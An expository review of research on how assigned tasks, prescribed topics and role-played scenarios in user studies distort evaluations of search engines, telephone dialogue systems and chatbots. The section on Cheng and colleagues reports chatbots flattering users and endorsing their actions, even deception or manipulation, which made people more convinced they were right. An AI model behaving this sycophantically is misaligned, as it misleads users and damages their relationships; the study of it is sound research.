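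A bias that affects both systems equally will distort the scores but may leave the ranking intact. Participants' belief in the new system is more likely to change the ranking, because it helps only that system. Giving participants specific goals can also distort a comparison, because turning a vague wish into a definite aim may be one of the more useful things an assistant does. In Schimpf and colleagues' trial, the career goals that people set with an AI coach scored 2.04 for specificity on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.75 for people who had no help. When a task sheet makes the goal specific before the session begins, an assistant that is good at this gets no credit for it.

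Assigned goals also put an assistant that asks questions at a disadvantage. Someone buying a gift for their father can answer a question about his watch in a few seconds and may find a better present as a result. The same question only delays a participant who is paid a flat fee, and they may rate the chatbot lower for it. Researchers who compare two designs on speed and satisfaction will then tend to pick the one that asks less. Letting participants bring their own goals would give them a reason to care about the answer, and people do spend longer on searches they chose themselves. But it can also distort the results through a selection effect, in which the tasks that enter a study differ from those left out, as when software developers withhold the tasks they would least like to do without AI.

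## Assigned and self-chosen tasks in web search and telephone dialogue

Before chatbots became common, researchers compared how people pursued assigned goals and their own goals in web search and on telephone lines that gave out bus times. The software in these studies is now outdated. The telephone systems often misheard callers, so their success rates don't show what an assistant can do today. The findings about how people behaved are more likely to apply to current assistants.

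### Searches that people did at home

In autumn 2005, Google and Keynote Systems recruited 401 people to resemble US internet users and gave them search tasks to do wherever they normally searched, usually at home. *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* (Russell and Grimes, 2007) reports the results. Participants were paid and didn't know that Google was running the study. They had two weeks to finish but typically did everything in one sitting of about an hour.

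Each participant had four assigned tasks: a local search, a product search, an image search and a news search. In one, they had to find the address of the Stop N Shop grocery store nearest to a given zip code. In another, they had to find a man's watch, as a gift, for less than $200. For a fifth task, participants had to think of something they were "genuinely interested in finding or learning about" and write down what they hoped to do with the information. The researchers later dropped the news searches because people who moved to a dedicated news site behaved very differently there. That left 1,188 assigned sessions and 399 self-chosen ones.

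| Per session | Self-chosen | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Median time | 182 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Mean number of different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Sessions with no reworded query | 78% | 62% |
| Mean uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own searches as on assigned ones but typed fewer queries. Dividing mean time by mean number of queries gives about 211 seconds per query for self-chosen tasks and 84 for assigned ones. People spent the extra time on the results, returning to the same results page more often and exploring further from it.

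The median number of queries per session was one for both assigned and self-chosen tasks. The difference in means comes from a minority of assigned sessions in which people kept rewording their queries. Over 95% of the sessions with more than four different queries were assigned, compared with 75% of all sessions.

These figures suggest that speed may be a poor way to score a search engine. The engine scored much worse on speed when people cared about the answer, but they may have stayed longer because they were finding things worth reading.

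### Possible reasons for the longer searches

After reviewing session logs by hand, Russell and Grimes thought that people were more engaged in their own tasks, while someone with no interest in a topic might accept any plausible answer to get through the test. They also noticed that people described their own aims loosely. A typical description was "find a leather jacket", with no price limit, so the searcher had no obvious place to stop. Alternatively, people may have worked out what they wanted as they searched. A jacket buyer may not know that they want a short one until they have looked at several long ones.

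The published measurements can't distinguish between these reasons, because all of them predict longer sessions and more returns to the results. A better test would compare loose and precise aims within the self-chosen searches. If engagement explains the longer sessions, people should spend a long time even on a precise search of their own, such as finding the right replacement part for a dishwasher. Russell and Grimes collected the written descriptions needed for this comparison, but they don't report making it.

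They suggest that people entered fewer queries for their own tasks because they had a clearer idea of those tasks or couldn't think of anything else to type. People can have a clear idea of a task even when its aim is loose, as the jacket buyer can know what to type without knowing which jacket to buy. The assigned tasks also supplied more words to try, such as the shop's name and the zip code, and had a definite answer that people could keep searching for.

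The same people did both kinds of task, in the same surroundings and for the same payment, so differences between people or places can't explain the results. Task type could, because all the self-chosen tasks were general web searches and none of the assigned ones were. For example, a search for a shop's address ends when the address appears, whether the task was assigned or self-chosen. Assigned local searches averaged 178 seconds, product searches 152 and image searches 132, so no single type of assigned task accounts for the whole gap in time. But without an assigned general search, the researchers can't tell how much of the gap came from who chose the task. Task type clearly affected the number of queries, since the assigned product searches were similar to the self-chosen searches on that measure.

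The self-chosen tasks were also somewhat artificial, because participants had to think of an interest when asked. Someone who needs a jacket before winter might search for even longer. Russell and Grimes recommend including people's own tasks in studies of behaviour over a whole session, and reserving assigned tasks for tests of particular features.

### Calls about a bus

In March 2005, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected an experimental telephone system, Let's Go, to the customer service line of Pittsburgh's bus authority. It took calls at night and at weekends, when no operators were on duty. Callers told it where they were, where they were going and when, and it read out a bus time. Its developers complained in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* (Raux, Bohus and colleagues, 2006) that most research in the field used "toy" systems, with students following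 scenarios.

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) surveys 15 earlier studies. Nearly all had participants complete fixed tasks in a set order. One study added two open tasks after seven fixed ones, and another asked people to enquire about at least four restaurants without saying which. Most studies recruited students or colleagues, and only one used a market research company to find likely users. Most paid people just for taking part, and only two offered a bonus for completing the tasks.

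The team then ran its own conventional laboratory study with 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh. It let them try the system for two minutes and then asked them to make three calls from a landline. Each task specified a starting point, a destination and a time, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7pm. The researchers used maps and pictures so that participants would choose their own words. They compared 102 of these calls with 200 calls that the public made to the same version of the system over four days.

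Participants completed 80.7% of their calls, while members of the public completed 67%. Participants also took more turns, used more words per turn and spoke faster. Members of the public interrupted the system, pressed keys and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues suggest that the participants were more patient and tried harder. The calls were nevertheless similar in structure. The two groups differed little in how often the system asked for and confirmed details or how often callers supplied them, although participants gave more yes-or-no answers.

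The completion figures can include calls that ended in a wrong answer, because the researchers counted a call as complete if the system gathered enough information to look something up and announced a result. When Raux and colleagues listened to a sample of completed calls from the public, they judged that 79% had succeeded. If the same share of completed calls succeeded in both groups in the later study, the success rates would be about 64% for participants and 53% for the public, but wrong answers may have been more common in one group.

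The researchers also had to guess what each member of the public wanted. In *Let's Go Public!* (2005), Raux, Langner, Bohus and colleagues had two people judge success from recordings, and the two sometimes disagreed. The team notes that a caller may hang up halfway because the bus has arrived. Some callers who were having trouble hung up and rang again immediately, which turned one enquiry into a failed call and a second attempt. So members of the public may have got what they needed more often than the call records suggest.

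### A need the scenarios left out

Let's Go answered the phone with "What can I do for you?" Most members of the public replied with a route number, while participants often began with their departure point or destination. Ai and colleagues observed that many callers already knew which bus to take and only wanted its times. The participants' scenarios were written for someone who knows where they are going but not which bus goes there.

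The laboratory calls could not have revealed this need, however hard participants tried. The team used pictures to avoid suggesting wording to participants, but a picture of a journey fixes the purpose of the call as firmly as a sentence does. Developers who relied on these calls might have built a system designed mainly to recognize place names.

The route numbers had already appeared in an experiment on live calls, in which Raux and colleagues tried three opening questions with about 1,000 calls for each. When the system asked "What bus information are you looking for?", many callers thought it was asking which route they wanted and gave only a number. The system could not understand 53% of first replies to "What can I do for you?", compared with 32% when it asked for a bus number or departure place and 29% when it asked about bus information. Completion rates were similar for all three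 questions. The team could make this comparison without assigning anyone a goal because it had thousands of callers.

Laboratory calls could also mislead developers about help messages. Members of the public asked for help more than participants did, but they also interrupted more, so they would often cut a long message short before it reached the useful part. Ai and colleagues therefore suggest shorter messages for the public. Raux's team had come to the same view from a year of live calls. In early 2006 it shortened the messages that followed a failure to understand, dropped some and added more specific ones. The system then recovered from 24.1% of these failures on the caller's next turn, up from 19.8%.

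The gap in completion between participants and the public is much weaker evidence about goals, because so much else differed. Participants called from a quiet room, while the public might call from a mobile phone in the street. Ai and colleagues found that 20% of the public's opening utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of participants'. Raux and colleagues found in 2005 that the system got 68% of words wrong with the public, while the same speech recogniser had got only 17% wrong with native speakers in controlled conditions. The groups also differed in how well they knew the buses, and only the public actually needed to catch one. However, one of the three assigned journeys needed a change of bus, which the system wasn't designed to handle, so participants might have done even better with ordinary trips. Noise and poor phone lines can explain failed calls, but not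 why people asked for times on a route they already knew.

Familiarity with the system matters too. In *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006) compared usability tests of another bus timetable system with 30 months of real use. Help requests, interruptions and silences all differed significantly, and the rate of explicit requests to quit was 65% in one setting and 3% in the other. According to Ai and colleagues, people in real use were also much less likely to ask the system to repeat itself. But Turunen and colleagues also found significant differences between early and later real use. Laboratory participants are usually new to the system they are testing, so some of the apparent effect of an assigned goal may come from inexperience. In *Assessment of spoken and multimodal applications*, Turunen, Hakulinen and Heimonen (2010)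 again reported major differences between laboratory and field studies.

### When the ranking changed

In 2010 the Spoken Dialog Challenge tested whether a ranking based on assigned goals would hold with the public, using four systems that different teams had built for the Pittsburgh bus line. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues) describes a controlled test with assigned scenarios, followed by a live test with the public. The organisers left one system out of the live test because it had connection problems and a low completion rate in the controlled test. A call counted as complete only if a person checking it by hand judged the answer correct. The table also gives the word error rate, roughly the share of words the speech recogniser got wrong.

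| | Completed, controlled | Completed, live | Word errors, controlled | Word errors, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 led System 4 by 15 percentage points in the controlled test but trailed it by 7 in the live one. Each gap is about two and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. A team that chose between them on the controlled results would have picked the worse system for Pittsburgh.

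Systems 3 and 4 also failed in different ways in the two tests, as the paper's percentages show when multiplied out.

| Share of all calls | System 3, controlled | System 3, live | System 4, controlled | System 4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended without an answer | 1% | 14% | 10% | 11% |
| Wrong answer that the bus wasn't covered or wasn't running | 0% | 18% | 0% | 11% |
| Wrong bus time | 9% | 3% | 16% | 6% |

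In the controlled test, wrong bus times were the main problem for both systems. When the public used the systems, wrong times were less common, but both systems often told people that no suitable bus existed when one did. Neither system had made that mistake in the controlled test, so the organisers had no warning of it.

Black and colleagues attribute much of the variation in live completion to speech recognition. System 3's word error rate rose by almost 15 percentage points with the public, and System 4's by about 8. They suggest that System 4 had the smaller increase because it asked for one piece of information at a time, which kept people's replies predictable. Callers in the controlled test may have depended less on such guidance, because most were speech researchers from the competing teams. They also usually called from quieter places, and most didn't know Pittsburgh. The change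 in ranking could have come from the callers' expertise or surroundings, so the Challenge can't show that assigned goals caused it.

Scoring was also a problem. If someone asks whether a bus goes from their stop to the airport, "No" may be correct, but Black and colleagues note that mentioning a direct bus two blocks away would be more useful. They ask whether success should be a matter of degree, and if so how to measure it. When the caller is a member of the public, the scorer also has to work out from the call whether that person would have walked the two blocks.

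*Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023), a later study, isolates the effect of the goal somewhat better by comparing conversations in which people had open or closed goals when using dialogue systems built for practical tasks. Open goals led to more irrelevant and unfaithful replies, including cases where the system responded as if it could handle requests that it couldn't. But people with both kinds of goal gave up on conversations because of the system's failings.

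### Shorter calls but longer searches

People pursuing their own goals gave both web and telephone systems less input. Searchers typed fewer queries, and callers took fewer turns and said less in each. In the Challenge, the public averaged 1.6 to 2.2 words per turn across the three systems, while the researchers averaged 2.3 to 2.9. Developers who test an assistant only on assigned goals may therefore give it more words and more attempts to learn from than ordinary users will.

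Searchers spent almost twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones, but the public's bus calls were shorter than the researchers' on every system: 111 seconds compared with 155 on System 1, 80 with 96 on System 3, and 126 with 154 on System 4.

Differences in what users needed probably explain part of this. Someone looking for a leather jacket can benefit from another five minutes of browsing, while someone at a bus stop who wants a departure time gains nothing from a longer call. Another part of the explanation may be that participants rushed through assigned tasks at home but persisted dutifully in the laboratory, though no study here varied supervision and the source of the goal separately.

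In both Pittsburgh comparisons, people completed tasks less often when the goals were their own. Russell and Grimes don't report whether searchers found what they wanted, so this difference may be specific to noisy telephone calls. The public also interrupted and asked for help more often, but that finding comes from the telephone too, where people have to wait for a voice to finish.

Researchers can't correct the times from an assigned-goal study by a fixed amount, because people use the same chatbot both for tasks they are willing to spend time on and for tasks they want done quickly. Someone buying a gift may happily spend an hour comparing presents, then ask when the shop closes and give up after one unhelpful reply.

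## Chatbot studies with assigned topics and acted-out scenarios

Unlike a bus information line, a chatbot can be used to talk about almost anything, so researchers often assign a topic and let participants decide what to say about it. Others write a scenario for participants to act out. People given a topic still draw on their own lives and opinions, whereas people acting out a scenario take the facts and the stakes from the researchers, as well as the goal.

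### Guided and unguided conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They asked each participant to choose subjects for six conversations: two could be about anything, two had to be about something that mattered to the participant or reflected their values, and two had to be about something people around them disagreed on.

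The guided conversations gave the researchers plenty of material on contested questions, which suited a project about how people differ in the answers they want. But because two-thirds of the requested conversations were guided, the full dataset can't show how often people bring up religion or abortion with a chatbot unprompted. The unguided conversations are better evidence on that, although participants asked for two of them still had to think of something to say, much as Russell and Grimes's searchers had to come up with an interest when asked.

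### A month of prescribed topics

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) paid people $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them one of three kinds of instruction. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as asking the chatbot to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. Others received non-personal prompts, such as discussing how historical events had shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything. The researchers also varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the chatbot's voice was neutral or expressive. Their analysis covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages.

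The main outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the researchers reported that, compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. They also linked non-personal topics to greater dependence among heavy users. However, one of their statistical models showed no significant effect of topic. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they reported no significant effect of topic or mode on any of the four outcomes.

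The experimenters' instructions made no detectable difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and dependence, whichever instructions they received. Heavy use may do harm, or people who are already lonely may talk to chatbots more. Random assignment can't separate these explanations here, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use.

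Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, close to the minimum, so the trial mainly tested the effect of a small amount of assigned use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, likewise found no significant effect on people's social health and relationships over 21 days. These results are reassuring about people who chat for a few minutes because a study asks them to, but we can infer much less from them about someone who spends two hours a night talking to a chatbot about their divorce. Researchers could learn more about heavy users by recruiting them and asking a random half to cut down.

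### What the prompts changed

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report three new studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* and then return to the same 28-day trial of 981 participants. They used one language model to summarise each conversation and another to sort the summaries by topic. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people with personal prompts, 9.6% among people who could talk about anything, and almost none among people with non-personal prompts.

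Emotional support was thus more than four times as common with the personal prompts as when people chose their own topics. Even 9.6% may be high for ordinary use. Shi and colleagues cite industry reports that put the share at roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose chatbots, although those reports may define emotional support differently. People in the open-ended group also filled in regular surveys about loneliness and dependence, a demand characteristic that could have steered them towards personal subjects. Assigned topics give researchers far more examples of how a chatbot responds to distress, but researchers can't use those conversations to estimate how often distress comes up.

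Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one answer, so the percentages for AI and humans add up to more than 100.

| Topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
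| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues found that a month of non-personal conversation did not make people more willing to confide in an AI. After adjusting for each person's initial willingness, they found that the other two groups became significantly more willing than the non-personal group. They conclude that preferences shift only when conversations turn personal.

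However, the size of the shift doesn't closely match the amount of emotional support. The personal group had more than four times as many emotional support conversations as the open-ended group, but its preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 9.5 in the open-ended group. A few personal conversations that people start themselves may affect them about as much as many that a researcher prompts. Or perhaps a few conversations of either kind produce most of the shift. To find out which is true, researchers could assign some people a personal prompt once a week instead of every day.

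The groups also differed before the conversations began. On day 1, 31.6% of people in the personal group would have chosen AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large only about once in 300 trials. A selection effect could explain them. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis, because many dropped out, skipped daily tasks or sent too few messages. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave if their daily email told them to do it. Adjusting for starting preferences helps when comparing the groups, but it can't account for how the people who left would have changed.

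Outside a study, people who find these conversations useless stop having them. A trial that requires daily use either keeps them talking or loses them from the data, and neither outcome matches what they would have done at home.

### Getting the partner you asked for

The claim that AI support is better "only when chosen" comes from two experiments with five-minute conversations. Participants described a significant emotional experience from the past month, then said whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner regardless of their preference and told them which kind it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

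Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by 1.22 points for satisfaction and 1.09 for enjoyment on a seven-point scale. They also felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who had asked for a human, those who got the AI did not rate it significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment than others rated the human. They were 0.52 points more satisfied, though, so even here the title is slightly too strong.

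Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people an AI or human partner, but people chose which one to ask for, and those who asked for an AI already differed from those who asked for a human. They thought of AI as much less judgmental than a stranger, while people who asked for a human expected a human to be far more supportive. The experiments therefore show that AI support works better for people who want it, but not that choosing it made it better. To test that, the researchers would need a yoked design, in which some people get the partners that others chose.

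Asking people what they want and then refusing it may also disappoint them. An ordinary assigned-goal study avoids this because participants don't expect a choice. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because people who asked for a human and got one rated the conversation no higher than people who asked for an AI and got a human.

The AI seems to have behaved the same way with everyone. When another language model scored its replies for empathy, the scores didn't differ according to what the participant had asked for. If that scoring is right, people rated similar replies differently. A team that tests a supportive chatbot on randomly assigned participants will therefore get an average over people who want one and people who don't, and that average may not describe either group. The chatbot's actual users will mostly be people who sought it out.

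People's attitudes shifted even when they didn't get the partner they wanted. After five minutes with the AI, people rated it as more supportive than they had expected, by 1.07 points out of seven. Those who had wanted a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as those who had wanted the AI had rated it at the start. Of the people who had talked with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human.

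Shi and colleagues present this gap as evidence that contact with AI draws people towards it, but their counts suggest that preferences changed mostly among people who talked with a human. Before the conversation, about 68% of the people who would talk with the AI preferred an AI, as did about 62% of those who would talk with a human. Preference for AI rose by about 2 percentage points after a conversation with the AI and fell by about 17 after one with a human. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, and assignment was not perfectly random because the software moved people to the AI if no human partner was available within three minutes. Still, the clearest change is that people who talked to a stranger found it less daunting than they had feared, rating the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected.

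In these experiments, the researchers assigned the topic, length and partner for each conversation, but participants talked about their own experiences. In many studies of advice, the task sheet also gives participants the experience to talk about.

### Acting the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, new to the scenarios, listed the conditions that might be responsible.

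In one scenario, participants played a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The scenario sheet also described the student's life and medical history. After small pilot studies, the researchers changed the scenarios from the third person to the second, so that participants would imagine having the problem instead of advising someone else.

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK, paid each £2.25 and gave most of them two scenarios. Some participants had to use a chatbot, randomly chosen from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

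| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

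People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, a little under half of the control group would have done so.

The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old, and current chatbots may do better with users. The trial is still useful because it shows where the information got lost. Averaged across the three models, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer.

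The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in 7 of those the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

When models suggested the right condition, they usually suggested wrong ones too. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

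### How much of the gap acting could explain

Everyone in the trial was acting, so there was no comparison group of real patients. Acting could have made participants worse at using a chatbot. A real patient who is asked about a stiff neck can try to bend it, but a participant can only look at the sheet, which may not mention necks. Participants also earned £2.25 however well they did, so they had little reason to ask a follow-up question or remember an unfamiliar name. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose to see whether the model would reach the right conditions without it, which someone with a terrible headache would be less likely to do.

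Acting could also have made the task easier. Doctors wrote the sheets, so participants already had the relevant facts in clear English. A real patient may not realise that a detail is a symptom, and may be too frightened to describe it well. Bean and colleagues, who used scenarios partly to avoid putting patients at risk, point out that the scenarios removed the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

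Acting might explain why people did worse than the models alone. It doesn't so easily explain why people with chatbots did worse than the control group, whose members had no chatbot but were also acting, for the same pay. Acting could explain that result only if it hurts chatbot users more than people who search the web. This is possible, because a chatbot depends on what the user tells it, while a search engine can return a page listing symptoms the user hadn't thought to mention.

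Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient from the same sheets. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while the models averaged 94.9% alone. So about 34 of the roughly 60 percentage points in the overall gap also appeared with simulated patients, which don't lack motivation the way human participants might.

The other 26 points should not be attributed to bad acting, however. The simulated patients probably knew far more medicine than the participants did, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario showed no relationship to how well participants did in it. The two groups may have lost information for different reasons.

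The gap was much smaller for choosing a course of action than for naming conditions. On choosing a course of action, the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 percentage points above the highest score any group of chatbot users could have achieved. A patient with a brain haemorrhage needs to go to hospital but doesn't need to know the term, and a participant who is only acting has even less reason to remember it. If acting inflated either gap, it was more likely the one for naming conditions.

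### Borrowed passwords and real ones

An older study, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), compared participants who had real stakes with participants playing a role. It tested whether people notice signs that a banking website may be fake. As Dhamija described it in a talk, 67 bank customers did common banking tasks, and each login came with a more alarming clue that the connection was insecure. The role-players used a password that the researchers gave them, while the others logged in to their own accounts with their own passwords.

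The researchers first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection. Next they removed a picture that the customer had chosen and was supposed to check for before logging in. Finally, they replaced the login page with a warning. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway.

| Clue | Playing a role | Using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a secure connection | All | All |
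| Customer's picture missing | All | 92% |
| Warning page | 63% | 36% |

Overall, the role-players behaved significantly less securely. Those whose instructions emphasised security were no more careful than the rest.

The researchers assigned goals to both the role-players and the people using their own accounts. The main difference was whose money was at risk. Role-players who stopped at the warning page would fail the task without protecting anyone, whereas customers might lose their savings if they continued. The comparison is imperfect because people also know their own bank's website better than an unfamiliar one, and only 22 people using their own accounts reached the warning page. Those people may have felt safer than they would at home because a university was running the study.

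If the researchers had tested only role-players, they would have correctly concluded that people ignore missing security signs but misjudged how many ignore a full-page warning.

### Hypothetical quarrels and real ones

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison for chatbots. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Across 11 models, they found that chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

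They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a written account of a quarrel and read either a sycophantic reply or one that challenged them. In the other, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a live chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

In both experiments, sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The effects were larger with the imagined quarrels, where sycophancy raised people's belief that they were right by about 62% and cut their willingness to repair the relationship by about 28%. With real conflicts, the changes were about 25% and 10%. People in both experiments also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more.

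Real conflicts may leave less room for persuasion. Someone who has argued with their sister knows what she said and how often it has happened before, and may already have settled on a view, whereas a participant who has just read about a quarrel knows only what is on the page. But Cheng and colleagues' experiments also differed in other ways. The imagined quarrels came from online posts whose readers had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the sycophantic reply contradicted a fairly clear verdict. In the real conflicts, some participants may well have been right. One experiment also used a single prepared reply, while the other used a conversation. Any of these differences could explain the difference in effect size.

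Even the participants with real conflicts discussed them with a chatbot because the researchers asked them to. Someone who opens a chatbot right after an argument may be angrier and more eager to hear that they were right, so sycophancy might affect them more than it affected participants recalling an old dispute.

### Which results survive real stakes

The sycophancy effect has the same direction in real conflicts as in imagined ones, although its size may differ. The finding that people overlook missing security signs also holds, almost unchanged, when the risk is real. However, a much smaller share of people ignored an explicit warning when their own money was at risk. Nobody has made the same comparison for the medical scenarios.

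One possible explanation for these results is that real stakes make people more careful about a danger they have noticed but do little to help them notice it. Bank customers didn't protect their own accounts when a picture was missing, apparently because most of them never noticed. A warning that filled the page was hard to miss. Flattery may be similarly hard to notice, since people who received sycophantic advice thought it was better advice. This explanation rests on only one small banking study and a pair of experiments that differed in several ways, but it gives some idea of what to expect from real patients.

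On this account, real patients would also leave out symptoms that they didn't know were important, so they would probably omit much of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants failed to give. Patients should do better than participants when a chatbot plainly tells them to go to hospital, because they have a reason to act on it. They may also pay closer attention when it lists possible conditions. But if two out of three conditions on the list are wrong, patients won't be able to identify the right one just because they care about the answer.

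## What participants tell the assistant when the task is written for them

The participants who played patients for Bean and colleagues often left out symptoms, even though doctors had already described those symptoms for them in plain English. Someone with a need of their own also has to find the words for it.

### Words, limits and a place to stop

The instruction "Find a man's watch under $200" gives participants words to type, a price limit and a stopping rule, since the first watch that fits the description completes the task. Someone buying a real gift has to decide whether it should be a watch, how much to spend and when to stop looking. Many people start looking before they have decided all this, like Russell and Grimes's searcher, who wanted a leather jacket but had no particular price in mind.

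Suppose the participant opens with "Find me a man's watch under $200" and the gift buyer with "my dad's turning 60 and I've no idea what to get him". The assistant can act on the participant's prompt immediately by searching for watches and listing those within the budget. If it asked whether the strap should be leather or steel, the participant would have to make up an answer. With the buyer's prompt, the assistant can guess and list popular presents for men of 60, or it can ask what the father enjoys and already owns. Asking is probably more useful, because the buyer knows about the hiking and the old watch but hasn't thought to mention them.

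### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured what happens when people relay a written question to a chatbot. The study used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Researchers normally give a model the full text of each question and mark its answer. Chang and colleagues instead gave the questions to 650 crowd workers, who each answered three alone and nine with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, both now old models. Some participants had to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, while others could use it immediately. All participants had to send at least one message but could write what they liked.

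Each model also answered every question 50 times from the full text. The table compares the models' share of correct answers with that of participants who could use the chatbot immediately.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Participant with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Participant with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
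| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o led Llama by about 25 percentage points on average when the models worked alone, but by only 9 when participants used them. Participants sometimes caught Llama's mistakes, and they needed little help with the moral scenarios, where they scored between 73% and 79% on their own.

To see how GPT-4o lost accuracy, Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which participants got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. It gave the right answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. Participants had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number that a maths problem depended on.

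In 69% of these failures, the participant's first prompt was not a near-exact rewording of the question. But only 34% of all conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the user passes on the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Up to 66% may therefore have opened with some other wording, so the 69% among failures may not be unusual.

The researchers stopped participants from copying and pasting the question, reasoning that someone with a real question would usually have no text to paste. But the participants could still see the full question on the screen. Some may have shortened it to save typing, and a shortened question differs from one that a person hasn't fully worked out.

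Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tell participants which question to answer, and that people might behave differently if they wanted the answer for themselves. They paid 10 cents per correct answer to reduce the problem. In pilot studies, the bonus raised accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, by 3 percentage points on average. The pilots suggest that a little more money wouldn't have changed much, but they don't show what participants would have typed if the question had been their own.

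### When researchers write the opening prompt

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, left participants even less to say. The 18 people in the study analysed data with an ordinary AI chat interface and two new AI tools that split the work into parts the user could edit. Every task began with a prepared request, such as "Show me the top five highly rated products by Nivea". The researchers designed the tasks so that the AI would make two mistakes unless the user stepped in. With this request, it would overlook Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings.

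Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that people don't use such tools this way, and that the design prevented them from studying how people phrase requests. It did ensure that everyone faced the same mistakes and that no one gained an advantage by copying more of the task description, which made it a sensible choice for comparing the tools. Participants felt more in control with the two new tools, although they were no faster or more successful. But an analyst who knew the company might have named the sub-brands in the first prompt and had nothing to correct.

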